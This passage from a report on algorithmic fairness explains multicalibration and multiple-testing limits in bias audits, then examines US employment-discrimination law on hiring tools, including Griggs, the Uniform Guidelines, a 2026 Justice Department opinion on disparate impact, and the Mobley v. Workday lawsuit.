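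Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects the scores as well. It extends calibration within groups to a very large collection of overlapping groups. For every group *G* in the collection and every score *v*, it requires that

| average of (outcome − score) among people in G with score v | ≤ α

where α is the largest error the developer will tolerate. The procedure has three steps:

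1. Search for a group and score at which the average error exceeds α.
2. Shift the scores of those people by the average error.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The process of shifting scores group by group always finishes. Shifting a group's scores by their average error δ lowers the group's mean squared error by δ². If the group makes up a share γ of everyone, the overall mean squared error falls by γδ². The overall error starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below zero, so if each group has a share of at least γ and each shift corrects an average error of at least α in size, there can be no more than 1/(γα²) shifts. The requirements for different groups never conflict, because a score equal to each person's true risk would meet all of them.

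Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, so a hospital still has to choose between calibration and equal error rates, the two standards at issue in the COMPAS dispute. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, which considers groups that combine several traits, describes how calibration guards against ranking a group too low in an emergency department's queue, while equal false negative rates guard against wrongly sending its members home more often than other patients.

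Testing many groups produces false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no traits, an auditor can form 9,920 groups from combinations of up to three. Even if the model treats them all correctly, testing each group at the usual 5% level will flag about 500. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests on names, of which about 150 would have looked significant by chance, and therefore applied a correction, after which 116 results remained significant. Such a correction can also miss real differences. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the gap was significant for only one.

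A stricter correction for all 9,920 groups raises the required z from 1.96 to about 4.6. Suppose a hospital's scores predict that 30% of its 200 homeless patients will need admission, when the true figure is 40%. An auditor who tested only that group would detect the error about 85% of the time, compared with about 8% for an auditor who tested every group. Using half the records to pick a few suspect groups and the other half to test them recovers some of this power, but each half then contains only 100 of the patients. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a related search for gaps in error rates that multiplies each gap by the size of the group. This keeps the search from focusing on tiny groups, but it can also miss a serious error that affects few people.

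The search can only combine traits that someone recorded. If a hospital's data do not show who is homeless, or an employer's data do not show who used which model, no algorithm will find those groups.

### Short lists and long ones

The loss of statistical power is a good reason for an auditor to test a few groups first, and the traits listed in the statutes are sensible candidates because people have suffered for them in many areas of life. Lawyers have other reasons to keep the list of protected traits short. Each added trait creates new legal claims over decisions that are mostly harmless, and a ban on different treatment can also stop useful treatment. For example, a doctor may rightly keep a homeless patient in overnight because he has nowhere to recover.

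Judges also worry that if they protect one more group, they will have no principled way to refuse others. Partly for this reason, the US Supreme Court declined to give people with intellectual disabilities special constitutional protection in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). It still struck down the Texas city's permit requirement for their group home, because the city had no rational reason for it. Unlisted groups therefore have some protection from governments, but a model whose ratings are roughly right would easily pass this rational-reason test.

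The list can change, however. After Chastity Jones lost her case, more than 20 states passed laws that define race to include hairstyles such as dreadlocks, and a legislature could do the same for dialect. Canadian judges can add grounds to those listed in the Charter. They ask whether people can change a trait "only at unacceptable cost to personal identity". That test fits a home dialect fairly well but fits homelessness poorly, because homeless people generally want to stop being homeless. An Ontario court refused in 2013 to recognise homelessness as a ground.

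The case for adding a group to a discrimination statute is strong when people shun its members wherever they go. If the problem is only that one model misreads certain people, a duty to check for errors would help them sooner than a legal claim. Such a duty can cover far more traits than a statute, because an employer or hospital loses some time checking a false alarm but pays damages if it loses a discrimination case.

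Bias involving unlisted traits is also easier to correct. Multicalibration adjusts the scores of particular groups. Title VII would prohibit an employer from doing this by race or sex in a hiring test, but the employer could raise the scores of people who wrote their own résumés.

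## US validation rules, the 2026 Justice Department opinion and the Workday lawsuit

American employment law once came close to requiring employers to check their selection tools for errors. If an employer's test rejected one race or sex much more often than another, federal guidelines told the employer to show that the test measured something the job required. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared those guidelines unconstitutional. A lawsuit against the software company Workday will show how much rejected applicants can still prove.

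### Griggs and the duty to validate

The guidelines grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965 the company's power station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests in addition to having a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

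The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because workers without diplomas or test scores were still doing those jobs well and nobody had shown that either requirement predicted performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that tests "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's validation study, partly because supervisors had ranked workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. A test whose scores match such rankings may only reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

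The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 turned these rulings into detailed instructions. They treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they accept three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | Example for a call-centre job |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work | Agents with higher scores resolve more calls |
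| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work | Applicants answer recorded customer calls |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | The test measures patience, and patient agents do better |

The Uniform Guidelines do not accept content validity for traits such as intelligence or personality. A vendor such as pymetrics, which says its games measure risk-taking or altruism, would therefore need to show criterion-related or construct validity.

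Under the guidelines, a criterion-related study generally needs a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. In a large study, even a weak correlation can meet this standard. With 400 employees, a correlation of 0.1 is barely significant, though it accounts for only 1% of the variation in performance. The guidelines therefore warn employers that regulators will look closely at a weak correlation from a large sample if the test has a large adverse impact.

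The guidelines do not require validation where there is no adverse impact, so they would not have required a study of the uneven hiring tool, which recommended 400 people from each group but missed far more of the qualified people in group B.

### Cleary's definition of a biased test

If a test had an adverse impact, the guidelines told employers to validate it and, if they had enough data, to check it for "unfairness". A test could be unfair if one group scored lower on it but did not do correspondingly worse on the job. This idea follows a 1968 definition by the psychologist Anne Cleary, who called a test biased against a group if it consistently made errors in one direction when predicting that group's results.

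Suppose an employer predicts job ratings from test scores with the line that fits group A:

predicted rating = 2 + 0.05 × score

| | Group A | Group B, unbiased test | Group B, biased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Average rating predicted by group A's line | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average rating on the job | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Group B scores 10 points lower in both cases, so a pass mark of 70 will probably have an adverse impact on it. But only the last column meets Cleary's definition of bias, because there group B does half a point better than its scores predict.

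Cleary compared Black and white students at three colleges. At two of them, the same regression line predicted both groups' grades about equally well. At the third, Black students got lower grades than the line predicted, so the test was not biased against them by her definition.

Her definition is close to calibration because it compares people with the same score. Like calibration, it depends on the recorded outcome, which here is the job ratings.

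Cleary's check can miss a failure of measurement invariance even when the ratings are fair. Suppose a test's reliability is 0.8, and the average ability is 70 in group A and 60 in group B. If the test measures both groups equally well, the best estimate of ability for anyone who scores 65 lies a fifth of the way back to their group's average, at 66 for A and 64 for B. Group B will do slightly worse than a common prediction line predicts. But suppose the test scores every member of group B 2.5 points too low. A member who scores 65 would have scored 67.5 on a fair test, so their estimated ability is also 66. The two effects cancel exactly, and the flawed test passes Cleary's check.

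The guidelines let an employer who found unfairness replace the test or change how it used the scores, so that each group's chance of selection matched its chance of success. In 1991 Congress banned adjusting scores or cutoffs by race or sex, which ruled out many of the possible changes in how scores were used.

### The opinion of June 9, 2026

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional as her agency applied it. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not. He left a narrower version of the theory in place, in which a disparity matters only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose, and the employer is liable only if the circumstances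 strongly suggest that it did.

This changes each of the three steps in a disparate-impact case:

| Step | The statute and the 1978 guidelines | The 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes it | The claimant must also rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices, and give specific facts from the start |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and necessary, usually through validation | The law presumes that the practice is job related, and it need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" |
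| Alternative | The claimant identifies a less harmful practice that serves the employer's needs | The alternative must work just as well, including on cost, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

The presumption covers background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements. It would probably cover an AI score too, since Gaiser applies the presumption to selection procedures in general. Under this standard, the employer using the uneven tool could easily defend it, because a tool that finds some qualified people counts as helpful.

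Duke Power had also required a diploma and aptitude tests. Gaiser reconciles his presumption with *Griggs* by pointing to the company's segregated jobs and the timing of the tests, which he takes as signs of a serious risk of deliberate discrimination. This is persuasive as history, but the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no such intent when it decided the case.

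He also concludes that the validation rules are unlawful. He counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and argues that the rules require far more of employers than the statute does.

His main reason for these changes is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional.

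This argument has some force for hiring software, because pymetrics' policy of retraining or abandoning models that failed its four-fifths test is hard to describe without mentioning race.

Gaiser's other main authority is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act's ban on practices with discriminatory results to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Gaiser reads Title VII the same way.

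### Replies from civil-rights lawyers

In a primer on the opinion, the National Women's Law Center replies that the law has never punished a statistical disparity alone. An employer can keep a practice that predicts who will do the job well, unless another practice would serve as well with less harm. The centre also objects that *Callais* concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment.

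Its strongest argument concerns the burden of proof. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers had to persuade the court that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed this in 1991. Title VII now requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job related, and the statute defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption that every ordinary requirement is job related comes close to restoring the rule that Congress rejected.

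The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and it left Scalia's question open in *Ricci*. A majority might eventually agree with Gaiser, but until then courts must apply the statute and existing precedent. His opinion guides only the executive branch. If an employer stops validating its tests because of the opinion, the EEOC will not sue over the disparity, but a rejected applicant still can.

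The opinion also leaves age claims aside. The Constitution treats age classifications far more leniently than racial ones, so Gaiser saw no comparable conflict there.

### What federal agencies and states have done

The Justice Department presented the opinion as a way of carrying out Executive Order 14281. That order, from April 2025, directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows.

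The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and HHS did the same in July 2026. Private claimants under Title VI have had to prove intent since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only agencies could still act on unintended effects, and these two have now given up that power.

The EEOC has acted on several fronts since June:

- It rescinded its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines on June 29. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.
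- It voted in July to propose ending the yearly report in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and job category, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The commission made the change final on December 8, by two votes to one, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports.
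- By October it had voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The Uniform Guidelines are close to repeal. The EEOC's regulatory agenda lists a final rule to rescind them, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed them from its own hiring rules, effective July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

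One part of the guidelines, the recordkeeping requirements, remains in place for now. Two weeks after the opinion, the White House budget office renewed its approval of them until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The EEOC plans to propose ending them too.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and only the Court or Congress can change that. The law on lending is less settled because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims. The regulator of national banks stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules.

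States have moved the other way. California's rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law banning AI that has discriminatory effects in employment followed in January 2026. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer with staff in several states may therefore need to validate a tool that federal officials presume to be lawful.

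### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate-impact case suits machine learning unusually well. An employer that uses a written exam may have no other exam available, but a developer can build hundreds of models from the same data. The search for a less discriminatory one goes like this:

1. Decide what the model must predict and how accurately.
2. Train many versions that differ in their inputs, their label or just their random starting point.
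3. Drop the versions that predict clearly worse.
4. Measure selection rates for the rest on data that played no part in training, and keep the version with the smallest disparity.

Race and sex are used only at the last stage, so the chosen model can still treat identical applications the same way. The health-risk score shows how useful such a search can be. The model trained on avoidable costs selected more Black patients and served the programme's purpose better.

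Alternatives are rarely so clearly better. Suppose an employer's current model is right about 1,600 of 2,000 past employees and has an impact ratio of 0.72, while an alternative is right about 1,592 and has a ratio of 0.86. The models' predictions differ for 200 people, with the current model right about 104 of them and the alternative about 96. Chance could easily produce that split, so a statistician would say there is no evidence that the alternative is worse. The 1978 guidelines, under which employers should choose the less harmful of two "substantially equally valid" procedures, would probably favour the alternative. Under Gaiser's standard, the employer can keep its current model, because eight extra correct predictions make the matter debatable.

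Running the search could also become legally risky. Gaiser writes that even neutral actions count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, which could cover the last stage. Yet he also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good, less harmful practice as a sign of discrimination, so an employer that found such a model might face suspicion whether or not it used the model. The majority in *Ricci* was more accommodating, saying that Title VII lets employers consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before using it on applicants looks more like designing a test than like discarding the results after people have taken it.

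Under the guidelines, an employer that validates a test should look for alternatives as part of the study. If the EEOC rescinds them, claimants will have to find an alternative themselves. They would need the training data, the model's inputs and the outcomes, which the employer or its vendor holds.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

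This choice addresses the problem that no single employer is responsible for the whole pattern. Applicants whom pymetrics never recommended would face the same problem. Title VII and the age-discrimination statute define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. The EEOC had supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday maintains that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions.

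The two cases also overlap because Mobley alleges that Workday's platform integrates pymetrics and that the algorithms learn only from a company's current employees. Workday says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' tools.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Lin reasoned that they shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on older people. She wrote that the answer would be the same for all of them even if employers gave the recommendations different weight.

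The pymetrics records cast doubt on that assumption, because the pooled ratio was reassuring even though there were disparities in particular jobs. If Workday's system behaves the same way, any single answer for everyone would be misleading for some jobs.

The age claim also depends on an unsettled point of law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the other way. Gaiser's opinion does not cover age claims, but they were already weaker, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age. Claimants cannot defeat that defence by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

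On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools in California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also revived a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software screened her out through patterns of medical leave, treatment and recovery, which would be proxies for disability. Lin dismissed a race claim based on disparate impact and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring, according to HR Dive.

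More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group, which would leave members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Members must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by the AI features, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the great majority. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

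The first argument is serious, because someone the software never scored cannot have lost a job because of its scores. The comparison between employers is much weaker. Suppose employers interview 5% of older applicants without the software and 3.5% with it. The ratio is 0.70, but a person who sent 100 applications would get five interviews without the software and three or four with it, and would describe both as almost constant rejection. Showing statistically that the two rates differ would take about 1,450 applications with the software and as many without it, along with the applicants' ages and results.

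The plaintiffs could get better evidence by adapting the name-swap test to age, changing only a cue such as a graduation date. The test would not require any real applicant's age, but it would require access to the tool as customers configure it. Like other tests of this kind, it could not rule out disparate impact.

Workday has run its own bias tests, but the plaintiffs are not allowed to see the data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company that tests its software through its lawyers can therefore learn of a disparity that the people affected cannot measure. Lin is due to hear the November motions on March 9, 2027.

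### When the legal categories disappear

New York City's audit rule, Local Law 144, depends partly on federal requirements. It takes its categories from the yearly report to the EEOC, which the commission has now voted to end. Read literally, the law will have no categories once the reporting requirement lapses. A court would more likely hold that the city adopted the categories as they stood in 2021, and the City Council could remove the doubt by listing them in the law. The rule's impact ratio, copied from the Uniform Guidelines, would remain in force if the guidelines were repealed, but the federal instructions on what to do after finding a low ratio would disappear.

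A company that designed its own audit to avoid federal liability might reasonably drop the ratio. Its software would keep rejecting the same people, and applicants in California or Illinois could still sue over it.

An audit of whether scores predict performance equally well for each group would be less exposed to such changes, because its question does not come from a statute. It would still need data on who belongs to which group. The guidelines' recordkeeping rules are a main reason American employers ask applicants for their race and sex, and without that information an auditor could not run Cleary's regression or apply the four-fifths rule.
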